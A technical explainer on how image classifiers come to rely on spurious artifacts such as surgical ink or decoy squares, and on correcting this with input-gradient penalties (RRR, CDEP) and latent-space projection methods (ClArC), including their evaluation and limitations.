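# Suppressing a learned concept in a classifier with input-gradient penalties, latent penalties and projection

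## How a classifier comes to rely on an artifact, and where it can be corrected

An image classifier is a program, today usually a deep neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each of several classes. Developers don't specify what distinguishes the classes, but adjust the program's parameters until its scores match the labels on a set of training images. Any feature that helps match the labels can therefore influence the predictions. Some of these features are artifacts, which are correlated with a class in the training data but give no valid reason for predicting it. Timestamps and hospital tags on X-rays can be artifacts. Several methods reduce a trained network's dependence on a known artifact without retraining it from scratch, but they risk losing useful information close to the artifact.

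Surgical ink on skin is a documented case. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a melanoma classifier that had European approval as a medical device and had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions. The investigators photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, both bare and with marks from a gentian violet pen. The classifier correctly classified 84.1% of the moles as benign when they were bare but only 45.8% when there was ink beside them, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. When the investigators cropped the images to the lesion, only 3 false alarms remained. That is fewer than on bare skin, so cropping presumably removed some other distraction besides the ink. The investigators suspected that ink misled the classifier because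 many of the melanomas in its training images had carried ink.

Ordinary testing misses this sort of fault because developers usually split one collection of images at random into training and test sets. If nine in ten inked training images show a melanoma, about nine in ten inked test images will too, so a rule that takes ink for melanoma does as well on the test set as it did in training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the effect with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing once the shapes moved to other positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all predict the class in the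 original pictures, so a test set with the same layout can't show which of them the network uses.

Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a decision rule that holds up on such a test but fails under changed conditions. Their medical example is a pneumonia detector that had become nearly perfect at recognising which hospital system an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions, but its predictions were surprisingly poor for hospitals outside the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) adds that the validation images developers use to choose between versions of a model often contain the same correlation, so the choice can favour the version that exploits it.

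Much of the literature calls this the Clever Hans effect, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was found in 1907 to be reading its examiner's body language. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) distinguishes such artifacts from backdoors, which are trigger patterns that an attacker plants in training images under false labels. A backdoor overrides everything else in the image, whereas a Clever Hans artifact occurs naturally alongside valid features of the class and is harder to find because it has a weaker effect on the classifier. Deciding whether a feature is an artifact also takes human judgement. Ink is an easy case, but grass behind a cow is harder because cows do stand on grass, and a classifier that relies on the grass fails only when the cow is somewhere else, such as on a beach.

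A very small classifier makes it easiest to see why training picks up an artifact even when valid features would be enough. Anders and colleagues trained logistic regression, which weights its inputs, adds them up and draws one straight boundary, on two classes that differ along the vertical axis. The boundary settled at a right angle to that axis. They then shifted some members of one class along the horizontal axis, as an artifact would, and trained again. The boundary tilted, although it still classified every point correctly. The training loss keeps falling as correct answers become more confident, and putting some weight on the artifact raises that confidence. Deep networks also have a simplicity bias, which means they tend to rely on whichever cue is easiest to fit, often a texture or a colour cast.

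More data of the same kind does not reliably help, since large collections contain shortcuts too. Deleting the affected images and retraining can help, but this also discards the valid information in those images, and retraining a large model is expensive. Researchers are therefore interested in repairing the existing model.

### Inside the network

A network computes its output layer by layer, and one can cut it at any layer. The layers up to the cut are the feature extractor, which turns an image $x$ into a list of $m$ numbers, the latent activation $a(x)$. The layers after the cut are the head $g$, which turns those numbers into scores. The whole network is

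$$f(x) = g(a(x)).$$

In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) split their networks at the last convolutional layer, where they expected different concepts to be furthest apart. They leave the best choice of layer as an open question.

Now let $f$ be the score of a single class. The input gradient, $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$ for each pixel value $x_i$, gives the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly. The latent gradient, $\nabla_a g(a(x))$, gives the corresponding rate for each activation in the hidden layer.

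A pixel means little on its own: the one in the top left corner belongs to ink in one image and to bare skin in the next. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore described concepts in the hidden layer. They collected images with a concept, say stripes, and images without it, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to the boundary is the concept direction, or concept activation vector (CAV), written $v$ and scaled to length 1. There are other ways of estimating $v$, and the choice matters a good deal. Given a direction, $v \cdot a(x)$ measures how much of the concept an activation contains, and

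$$S(x) = \nabla_a g(a(x)) \cdot v$$

measures how fast the score rises when one adds a little more of it.

These two quantities are easy to confuse. If an image contains a lot of the artifact but the head gives it no weight, $v \cdot a(x)$ is large and $S(x)$ is zero.

Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have directions that are far from perpendicular. When an artifact's direction overlaps with directions that carry valid information, the two are entangled, and suppressing one removes part of the other. If a valid feature lies along a unit vector $u$ and the artifact along a unit vector $v$, with $u \cdot v = 0.6$, removing everything along $v$ shortens $u$ to 0.8 of its length. At $u \cdot v = 0.9$, less than half is left. The digits of a timestamp plausibly share features with the digits on a digital clock, so a network that no longer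 responds to timestamps may well get worse at recognizing clocks. Such a loss, whether of valid information or of accuracy on images without the artifact, is called collateral damage.

### Where to intervene, and what it takes

RRR (Right for the Right Reasons) acts at the input by penalising, during training, the input gradient at pixels that someone has marked as irrelevant. The Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods act in a hidden layer. Anders and colleagues introduced the framework, and Dreyer and colleagues added RR-ClArC to it. A-ClArC and RR-ClArC require fine-tuning, a short further round of training for the head. During fine-tuning, A-ClArC adds the artifact's component to the activations so that it no longer distinguishes the classes, while RR-ClArC penalises the latent gradient along $v$. P-ClArC needs no further training because it inserts a fixed projection that sets the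 component along $v$ to one reference value for every image.

In practice, these methods differ in the annotation they need. RRR needs a mask for each image, marking the artifact's pixels. Masks are slow to draw, and for some artifacts no useful mask exists. A shift in brightness, for example, affects every pixel, so the mask covers the whole image, including valid features, and the penalty cannot target brightness alone.

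The ClArC methods need only a label per image for whether the artifact is present, and only for enough images to estimate $v$. This is a much lighter requirement, but Delzer and Bender point out that such labels rarely exist in practice. They tried to produce them automatically by clustering heatmaps, which worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the correlation.

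### Measuring a correction

The simplest check is to compare the classifier's accuracy on a clean test set, where no image contains the artifact, with its accuracy on a biased one, where every image does, whatever its true class. An artificial artifact can be inserted into every image. For a natural one, researchers usually use the test images that already contain it. Dreyer and colleagues used such a subset to test a ResNet-18 that decides whether a person in a portrait has blonde hair. Its training data, the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs, contained many dark-haired men in suits. The network's accuracy was 96.8% on clean images and 58.3% on images with a collar, where random guessing would get 50%.

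Clean and biased accuracy both matter, because a correction can close the gap between them by making the classifier much less accurate. In the same study, P-ClArC stopped the collar from lowering one network's accuracy, but clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 56.6% and biased accuracy from 82.8% to 60.8%. In principle, clean accuracy can also rise if the network uses a better strategy once the shortcut is gone.

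Another measure uses attribution methods, which spread a prediction back over the pixels and draw the result as a heatmap. Let $R_i$ be the relevance of pixel $i$, and let $M_i$ be 1 on the artifact and 0 elsewhere. The artifact's share is

$$\frac{\sum_i |R_i M_i|}{\sum_i |R_i|}.$$

Like RRR, this measure needs a mask, so it has nothing to offer for brightness shifts.

The TCAV (Testing with CAVs) score uses the hidden layer instead. It is the share of images for which $S(x) > 0$, meaning the class score rises along the concept direction. Kim and colleagues counted over all images of one class, whereas Dreyer and colleagues count over images with the artifact. A TCAV score near 1 means that the artifact almost always raises the class score, a score near 0 that it almost always lowers it, and 0.5 that it has no consistent effect. The blonde-hair network scored 0.21, so strengthening the collar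 concept lowered the blonde score for about four in five collar images. Since any random set of images also yields some direction, Kim and colleagues re-estimated $v$ many times, typically 500, and kept only concepts whose scores differed significantly from 0.5.

TCAV ignores the size of the effect. If the head is linear, $S(x)$ is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, however faint the influence. A network in which the artifact strongly raises the scores of half the images and strongly lowers those of the other half gets 0.5, the ideal TCAV score. For this reason, Dreyer and colleagues also report the average of $|S(x)|$.

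The measures sometimes rank the methods differently. In one comparison on medical data in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), P-ClArC scored best on both heatmap share and TCAV but did poorly on the biased test set. When the measures conflict, accuracy on the biased test set deserves the most weight, because it is the only one that measures whether predictions are correct when the artifact is present.

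### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Part of the disagreement arises because "removing" an artifact can mean different things. It can mean that adding or deleting the artifact no longer changes the network's output, that the artifact can no longer be recovered from the hidden layer, or that it no longer appears in the heatmap.

A network can meet the aim of non-use while the artifact stays perfectly readable from its activations. For example, if a linear head $g(a) = w \cdot a + b$ has $w$ orthogonal to $v$, moving the activations along $v$ doesn't change the output, but $v \cdot a(x)$ still separates inked images from clean ones. RR-ClArC always leaves the artifact as readable as before, because it has to freeze the feature extractor to preserve the meaning of $v$, and so the activations don't change.

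A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Its success doesn't show that the network relies on the property either, though researchers often take it as a sign that it does. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) argues that success shows only that the information can be extracted. It tests for reliance in language models by removing a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the representation and measuring how much the model's word predictions change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, adds that the test works only if the removal takes out that one property and leaves the rest. When directions are entangled, the removal also takes out valid information, and that loss may cause the change in output.

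A clean heatmap is the weakest of the three goals. Anders and colleagues cite work in which researchers altered networks so that the heatmaps showed whatever the researchers chose while the predictions stayed the same. Those changes were deliberate, so they don't show that an ordinary gradient penalty has this effect. But milder mismatches also occur unintentionally. In the timestamp experiment of Dreyer and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, RRR left a VGG-16 network with less of its relevance on the timestamp than RR-ClArC did (6.8% versus 8.7%), but biased accuracy was also lower with RRR (49.6% versus 62.6%).

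People are not good at reading these maps either. Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs with captions printed in them, and used accuracy on caption-free images to determine whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption. They then showed heatmaps from these networks to 50 online workers, who identified the right one 52% of the time, where chance was 50%. The workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

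## Grey squares in handwritten digits: penalising input gradients

The simplest heatmaps show the size of the input gradient at each pixel. *Right for the Right Reasons* (RRR; Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses the same quantity as a training penalty.

Let $p_{nk}$ be the probability that the network assigns to class $k$ for training image $n$, and let $y_{nk}$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The mask $M_{ni}$ is 1 if someone has marked pixel $x_{ni}$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. RRR minimises

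$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,i}\Big(M_{ni}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_j \theta_j^2 .$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which falls as the correct class receives more probability. The last is weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters $\theta_j$. Only the middle term is specific to RRR. It sums the log probabilities of all the classes and penalises the squared derivative of this sum with respect to each marked pixel. Images without a mask add nothing to this term, so one can mask only part of the training set.

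The logarithms matter because probabilities flatten out when a network is confident. With two classes, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the network's raw score for the first class. A pixel that changes $z$ at rate $z'$ changes $p$ at rate $p(1-p)z'$, but it changes $\log p + \log(1-p)$ at rate $(1-2p)z'$. At $p = 0.99$, the first rate is about $0.01z'$ and the second is $-0.98z'$. Penalising the gradient of $p$ itself would therefore hardly affect the images that the network classifies most confidently, including those where the confidence comes from the artifact. Ross and colleagues found that the logarithmic version worked best in practice.

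They penalised gradients at irrelevant pixels, where the right value is always zero, rather than rewarding large gradients at relevant ones. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradients at relevant pixels should be. Many should be small, because a slight change to a valid feature shouldn't alter the prediction much when the image is far from the decision boundary. They chose a penalty over deleting the marked pixels because people draw masks imprecisely, and a penalised network can still make some use of a pixel marked by mistake.

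Ross and colleagues recommend raising the weight $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large, rather than choosing it by validation accuracy, which can be higher for a network that still uses the artifact. In most of their experiments this meant a value of 1,000, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. At much higher values, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than guessing.

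### Decoy MNIST

Their best-known test uses Decoy MNIST, a version of the standard MNIST handwritten digits with a grey square, four pixels by four, added to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images the square's shade is $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so zeros have white squares and nines have nearly black ones. The biased test set has squares of random shade.

The network was small, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On the ordinary digits it reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% on the test set. On Decoy MNIST it reached 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test set. Guessing would get 10%, so the network must have learned something about the shapes of the digits too. When Ross and colleagues trained it again with masks over the squares, its test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as on the ordinary digits.

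The same pattern appeared in a dataset without images, which joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours so that either set could predict the label. A network trained on both averaged 92% accuracy on test data, but 81% once the flower measurements were removed. With a gradient penalty on those four inputs, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

The conditions in both experiments favour the method. The experimenters had inserted the artifacts themselves, so they could make exact masks with no extra effort, and the artifacts occupied their own pixels or columns.

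### Moving between rules

Decoy MNIST has a right rule and a wrong one, but Ross and colleagues also built a dataset with two equally good rules so that they could watch the penalty move a network from one to the other. The images were 5 × 5 grids of pixels, each in one of four colours. In class 1, the four corners were the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. In class 2, neither condition held.

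Without masks, the network learned the corner rule every time. With masks on the corners, it could learn the top-row rule instead. Ross and colleagues counted the pixels whose gradients were at least 67% as large as the largest one. Nearly all of these lay in the corners or the top row, and the top row's share grew as $\lambda_1$ and the number of masks increased. Over a wide range of settings the network combined both rules, so if a penalty is too weak or covers too few images, the network can still rely partly on an artifact. Switching fully to the top-row rule took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch included masked images.

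Masking the corners lowered accuracy until the training set passed a certain size. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn from examples than the corner rule, because three pixels can all have different colours in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four. Even a correction that removes no valid information may therefore need more data if the remaining rule is harder to learn than the artifact.

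The penalty can also be used to find rules that nobody has marked. The first network is trained without masks. The inputs with the largest gradients for each training example are then masked, and a new network is trained with a penalty on those inputs. Each new network's largest gradients add more inputs to the masks for the next, until accuracy drops or the gradients stop changing. On the coloured grids, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third had noisy gradients and low accuracy because there was no third rule.

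On Decoy MNIST, the procedure recovered the baseline accuracy after one repetition, without any information about the squares. In the last repetitions, some networks began to use the squares again. On a set of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high while test accuracy was unstable. The procedure marks whatever the previous network used, valid or not, so a person who knows the subject still has to choose among the resulting networks.

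### When the artifact shares its pixels

The penalty lost almost nothing on Decoy MNIST because the squares cover background. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, repeated the experiment with a convolutional network and got the same result, with RRR raising test accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%. They then tried an artifact that lies on the object itself, giving each digit its own colour in training and inverting the colours in the test images. The uncorrected network relied almost entirely on colour, so it classified only 0.2% of the test images correctly, far below chance, and RRR scored the same.

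Colour and shape occupy the same pixels here. A network has to respond to those pixels to read the shape, so a penalty strong enough to stop it from using colour would also stop it from using shape. Rieger and colleagues saw this happen with expected gradients, a related method that averages gradients over many inputs. The method reached 10% accuracy, but only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image.

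Their own method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), did better, at 31.0%. It penalises a different attribution. Contextual decomposition splits the network's raw scores into two parts, layer by layer: $\beta(x_S)$, which comes from a chosen group of pixels $S$, and $\gamma(x_S)$, which covers everything else. CDEP replaces RRR's middle term with

$$\lambda\sum_n\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{n,S}) - t_{n,S}\big\rVert_1 ,$$

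where $t_{n,S}$ is the contribution that the developer wants the group to have, after a conversion of the scores to probabilities. For a patch or a square the target is zero. For the coloured digits, Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels, sampled from the places where digits usually appear. A single pixel carries colour but no shape, so the network could still use groups of pixels. Even so, 31.0% is a long way from what shape alone allows, and as they point out, converting the images to greyscale would have solved this toy problem completely.

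When the mask has to cover the whole image, as with a brightness shift, its entries are all 1 and RRR becomes a general penalty on input gradients, of the kind Drucker and Le Cun proposed in 1992. This penalty can't single out the artifact, but Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, used it to make networks harder to fool with small changes an attacker chooses.

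RRR also penalises the wrong quantity for brightness. Brightening every pixel slightly by the same amount changes the output $f$ at the rate $\sum_i \partial f/\partial x_i$. This sum can be zero while the individual gradients are large, as in a network that responds only to contrast between neighbouring pixels. Such a network already ignores brightness, but RRR would still penalise it, because the penalty sums the squares of the individual gradients. This is consistent with the heatmaps of Dreyer and colleagues, in which RRR tended to fail on artifacts of this kind.

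In the skin-lesion images that Rieger and colleagues used, about half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch next to them and none of the malignant ones do. The patches and lesions occupy different pixels, and a segmentation program could find the patches by colour. On images without patches, RRR lowered the AUC (the probability that the network ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one) from 0.87 to 0.75, while CDEP raised it to 0.89. Rieger and colleagues concluded that gradient penalties impede the learning of relevant features. But RRR has to differentiate through a gradient, which takes so much memory that they had to use small batches and a low learning rate and skip a wider search for good settings. These constraints may have contributed as much to the drop as the penalty did.

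### Penalising other attributions

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares RRR with five related methods. RRR-G applies the penalty to Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap computed from a convolutional layer and enlarged to the size of the image. RBR (Right for the Better Reasons) uses influence functions, which involve second derivatives. CDEP is described above. HINT rewards attention to relevant pixels, an approach Ross and colleagues had decided against. CE (counterexamples) leaves the loss unchanged and adds copies of the training images in which random values replace the marked pixels.

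All six methods were tested on Decoy MNIST and on Decoy FashionMNIST, a version with pictures of clothing. Each method was also run with arbitrary masks that covered neither the square nor the object. These masks carry no useful information, so they should not change accuracy.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST, test accuracy | Decoy FashionMNIST, test accuracy | Change on Decoy MNIST with arbitrary masks |
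|---|---|---|---|
| Data without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | – |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | +3.3 points |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 78.6% | −4.2 points |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | −22.1 points |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | +17.8 points |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | +4.1 points |
| CE | 98.9% | 87.7% | +0.3 points |

RRR recovered the full accuracy on both datasets. HINT made no difference on the clothing, probably because a network can attend to the object and still use the square. CDEP's accuracy on the digits rose by 17.8 points with meaningless masks and by 18.2 with correct ones, so nearly all of the gain must have come from something other than the information in the masks. This makes it harder to explain why CDEP did better than RRR on the coloured digits.

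A few dozen masks were enough for RRR to overcome the squares. On the digits, masks that covered only the top half of each square worked almost as well as complete ones. On the clothing, half masks gave a gain of 24.2 points, compared with 31.1 for complete masks. Half masks worsened CE's results the most, because its extra training images still contained the other half of the square.

A method for repairing an existing model also has to work on a network that already relies on the artifact. Friedrich and colleagues trained networks for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) before switching the correction on. With RRR, accuracy dropped sharply and then recovered. It did not recover with CDEP or RBR, though more tuning might have helped.

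On skin lesions, none of the six methods improved test accuracy. RRR scored 88.1% and the uncorrected network 88.4%, so the large loss that Rieger and colleagues had seen did not recur. But Friedrich and colleagues found that RRR-G reduced the share of the patch area with above-threshold attribution from 35.2% to 0.9% in Grad-CAM maps. In maps from LIME, a method that estimates relevance by hiding parts of the image, the share fell only from 63.6% to 34.7%. Each method tended to reduce attribution to the patch most in the kind of map it was trained on. The RRR network's heatmaps also highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, another likely artifact, so penalising the use of one artifact doesn't ensure that the network will rely on relevant features instead.

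### Changing the map without changing the predictions

Friedrich and colleagues take the cleaner heatmaps as evidence that the methods work even where accuracy does not improve. A serious objection is that for any classifier there is another with the same outputs on the data but an almost arbitrary gradient map, as Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*.

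If realistic images form a surface with $d$ dimensions inside a pixel space with $D$ dimensions, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$, then the outputs on the surface determine the gradient only in the $d$ directions along it. One can choose the gradient freely in the remaining $D-d$ directions. After a suitable rescaling, the mean squared difference between the resulting gradient map and any target map is at most $d/D$.

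In their example, a bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds taxes, which are always 40% of income, as another input. The quantity $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes gender look negligible even though it affects the score exactly as much as before.

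The same trick works on images. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the outputs of an original network while their heatmaps showed the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. Their training loss was

$$\sum_n \lVert g(x_n) - \tilde g(x_n)\rVert^2 + \gamma\sum_n \lVert h_{\tilde g}(x_n) - h^t\rVert^2 ,$$

where $g$ is the original network, $\tilde g$ the manipulated one, $h_{\tilde g}$ its heatmap and $h^t$ the target. This looks a lot like RRR, which also combines a term for the predictions with a term for the map and has zero as its target at the marked pixels. In their paper on ClArC, Anders and colleagues conclude that methods such as RRR and CDEP cannot guarantee a change in how the network uses its inputs.

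The resemblance is limited, because the manipulated network has to copy the original's predictions, whereas an RRR network only has to match the labels and so can give up the artifact. In Decoy MNIST's training images, the shade of the square never changes unless the digit does too, so the labels don't determine how the network should respond when only the shade changes. RRR favours networks that respond little. The same freedom allows someone to disguise a network's reliance on an artifact and allows RRR to remove that reliance. The heatmap doesn't show whether the reliance was disguised or removed, and a small gradient at the training images doesn't rule out a response to larger changes.

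Accuracy on biased test data can show whether a penalty changed a network's predictions or only its heatmaps. If only the heatmaps changed, the network would still misclassify images with misleading squares, and its accuracy on Decoy MNIST would stay at 55%. The corrected network of Ross and colleagues reached 96%, which is good evidence that it had stopped relying on the shade of the squares. The skin-lesion results don't provide such evidence. Friedrich and colleagues removed all images with patches from their test set. Rieger and colleagues also tested on a set that included them, but every patch in it was next to a benign lesion. Testing whether a corrected network would still call a melanoma benign because of a patch would require inserting patches into images of melanomas.

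## Coloured digits and skin lesions: changing activations in a hidden layer

A penalty on input gradients failed on the coloured digits of Rieger and colleagues because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. A hidden layer may separate them better, since one direction in it can represent colour while others represent shape. The ClArC methods rely on such a separation. Anders and colleagues first posted their paper on these methods in 2019 and published it in *Information Fusion* in 2022.

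*Class Artifact Compensation*, a summary from Fraunhofer HHI, where several of the developers work, divides the procedure into three steps: identifying an artifact, estimating a model of it, and changing the predictor to compensate for it. For the first step, the developers use Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which analyses the heatmaps of many images together. In a hidden layer, the model of the artifact can be as simple as a concept direction $v$ and a reference point $z$.

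### One map for both methods

Any latent activation $a$ can be split into a part along $v$ and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$a = (v\cdot a)\,v + \big[a - (v\cdot a)\,v\big].$$

ClArC keeps the remainder and replaces the number $v\cdot a$, the amount of artifact in this activation, with the fixed number $v\cdot z$. The result is

$$h(a) = a - (v\cdot a)\,v + (v\cdot z)\,v = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z .$$

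Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $vv^\top$ is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along $v$. Because $v$ has length 1, $v\cdot h(a) = v\cdot z$ for every image. The map moves each activation to the nearest point on a single flat surface at right angles to $v$, so no smaller change would give them all this artifact component, and applying the map again has no effect.

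P-ClArC and A-ClArC both use this map, but with different reference points. P-ClArC sets $z$ to the mean activation of examples without the artifact, so every image gets the artifact component of an average clean image. It inserts the map into the network as a fixed layer and changes nothing else. A-ClArC sets $z$ to the mean activation of examples with the artifact, so every image gets the artifact component of an average image that contains it. It then fine-tunes the head on these activations.

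The reference point is a vector with as many entries as the layer has activations, but it affects the result only through the number $v\cdot z$. Setting this number to zero could move every image, including the clean ones, to a region where the head may have received no activations during training, because the component of clean images along $v$ can average well above or below zero. Using the clean mean as the reference point avoids this.

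### What the map does to a linear head

Take a head that computes one class score as $w\cdot a + b$. With the map in front of it, the score becomes

$$w\cdot h(a) + b = \big[(I - vv^\top)\,w\big]\cdot a \;+\; b + (w\cdot v)(v\cdot z).$$

This is again a linear head. Its new weights are $(I - vv^\top)w$, the old weights without their component along $v$, and its new bias is $b + (w\cdot v)(v\cdot z)$. The reference point appears only in the bias, so a poor choice of $z$ shifts every image's score by the same amount. This can push many images across the decision boundary, but it doesn't bring back the artifact's influence. Replacing the head's old weights and bias with the new ones gives a corrected network that needs no more computation than the original.

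For a single image, the correction changes the score by

$$(w\cdot v)\,(v\cdot z - v\cdot a).$$

The first factor is how strongly the head relies on the artifact direction, and the second is how far the image's artifact component is from the reference value. P-ClArC doesn't change the score if the head gives the direction no weight. If the head relies on it, an image with a lot of the artifact loses the extra score the artifact gave it.

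Most heads are nonlinear and have several layers, but part of the result still holds. Changing $a$ along $v$ no longer changes $h(a)$, so it doesn't change the output of any head. The sensitivity $S(x)$, measured just before the inserted layer, is therefore exactly zero for every image. It would be zero even if $v$ were a poor estimate of the artifact's direction, so measures based on $S(x)$ at that point are not evidence that P-ClArC worked.

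### Two assumptions

The map removes the artifact without altering other information only if the directions of all other concepts are at right angles to $v$ and clean examples don't vary along $v$.

To see what happens when a valid concept isn't at right angles to $v$, let its direction be a unit vector $u$. Adding one unit of this concept originally raises a linear head's score by $w\cdot u$. After the projection, it raises the score by

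$$w\cdot u - (u\cdot v)(w\cdot v).$$

The loss is the product of the entanglement, $u\cdot v$, and the head's reliance on the artifact direction, $w\cdot v$. Suppose $w\cdot u = 1$ and $w\cdot v = 2$, so the head responds twice as strongly to the artifact as to the valid concept. If $u\cdot v = 0.3$, the loss is 0.6 and the valid concept's effect falls from 1 to 0.4. If $u\cdot v = 0.6$, the effect becomes $-0.2$, so the valid concept now counts against the class. For the same entanglement, networks with a larger $w\cdot v$ lose more, and these are also the networks that most need correction.

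*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) found that in convolutional networks some neurons encode only spurious features, while others encode both spurious and valid ones. A clear set of neurons that encoded only spurious features was harder to find in vision transformers, a newer type of image network. These results make it doubtful that a network will keep artifacts and valid features apart by itself. They don't test the assumption directly, because a concept direction usually combines many neurons, and two such directions can be at right angles even if they share neurons.

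Clean images need no correction, and P-ClArC leaves them unchanged if they all have the same component along $v$, since that component then equals the reference value. If their components vary, P-ClArC removes that variation. With a linear head, the clean images' average score stays the same, because $z$ is their mean, but individual scores rise or fall. This does the most harm when the variation is related to the classes. For example, if clean melanomas lie further along $v$ than clean moles, the projection removes a difference that the head could legitimately have used.

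The two assumptions are connected because a valid concept that overlaps with $v$ will usually make clean images with that concept differ along $v$ from clean images without it. Before applying the projection, a developer can check for such a difference by comparing the average of $v\cdot a(x)$ over the clean images in each class. This requires only the class labels and the artifact labels already used to estimate $v$. A large difference is a clear warning, though similar averages don't prove that the projection is safe.

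### Why A-ClArC has to retrain the head

Suppose that only images of class A carry the artifact in training, so all the class B training images are clean. P-ClArC moves images towards the clean level, where the training data include both classes. Delzer and Bender explain that fine-tuning is unnecessary in this idealised setting, because the boundary that relies on the artifact and the ideal boundary give the same predictions for images without the artifact.

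A-ClArC moves the activations of class B images into a region where the head's original training data contained only class A, so the existing head would misclassify them. With a linear head, a clean image's score for class A rises on average by $(w\cdot v)(v\cdot z^+ - v\cdot z^-)$, where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the mean activations with and without the artifact. Fine-tuning has to undo this. Since every training image now has the same component along $v$, the head can't lower its loss by using that component to distinguish the classes, and has to rely on other differences between them.

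A-ClArC adds the artifact to every image's activations to make the network ignore it. The original head already classifies most clean images correctly, so fine-tuning it at the clean level would leave it little to correct. Its errors are on images of class B with the artifact. The training set doesn't contain such images, so A-ClArC creates activations that stand in for them.

Making the artifact uninformative during fine-tuning doesn't force the head to stop responding to it. Write $c = v\cdot z^+$ for the component that all the activations now share. With a linear head, the score is

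$$w\cdot h(a) + b = \big[(I-vv^\top)w\big]\cdot a + c\,(w\cdot v) + b,$$

so $w\cdot v$ acts as a second bias. Lowering either $b$ or $w\cdot v$ can correct the inflated scores, and nothing in the classification loss requires $w\cdot v$ to reach zero. As long as the map stays in place, this is harmless. If a developer removes the map after fine-tuning, whatever is left of $w\cdot v$ responds to the artifact again. Images with an average amount of the artifact then get about the score for which fine-tuning adjusted the head, but clean images get a different one, so the error can move from the biased test set to the clean one.

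Retraining also has an advantage when the artifact made the training task so easy that the head gave little weight to shape. P-ClArC can only use what the original head learned, so removing the artifact leaves a head that classifies shapes poorly. A-ClArC can increase those weights, provided that the frozen layers below still encode shape.

### Frozen layers and other classes

Those layers have to stay frozen because $v$ and $z$ describe the activations they currently produce. If fine-tuning changed the layers, they could encode the artifact along a different direction, while the map would still fix the component along $v$. The training loss would favour this change because the artifact still correlates with its class in the training images, so encoding it along another direction would again give the head a useful shortcut.

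Even with freezing, the head can still use the artifact if the layer already encodes it along two directions and $v$ captures only one of them. P-ClArC leaves the head's existing weight on the second direction unchanged, whereas fine-tuning with A-ClArC may increase it, because that direction is now the easiest remaining way to use the artifact.

Both methods affect every class, not only the one with the artifact, because the map $h$ doesn't depend on the true or predicted class and the whole head receives its output. With several linear class scores $w_k\cdot a + b_k$, P-ClArC removes the component along $v$ from every $w_k$. If developers suppress grass because a network relies on it to recognise cows, they also suppress it for a class such as "meadow", where it is valid evidence. A-ClArC has the same problem because during fine-tuning the head receives the same amount of grass for cows,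 meadows and all other classes. Fraunhofer HHI lists later variants that respond to these problems, including RR-ClArC, which allows correction of single classes, and R-ClArC, which applies the projection only under certain conditions to limit its effect on performance.

### Coloured MNIST

Anders and colleagues first tested their methods on handwritten digits with colour as the artifact. As they increased the share of test images that were poisoned (carried the artifact), accuracy fell only slightly with both methods. This is a better result than RRR's failure on the coloured digits of Rieger and colleagues, but the experiments used different test images, so the accuracies aren't directly comparable.

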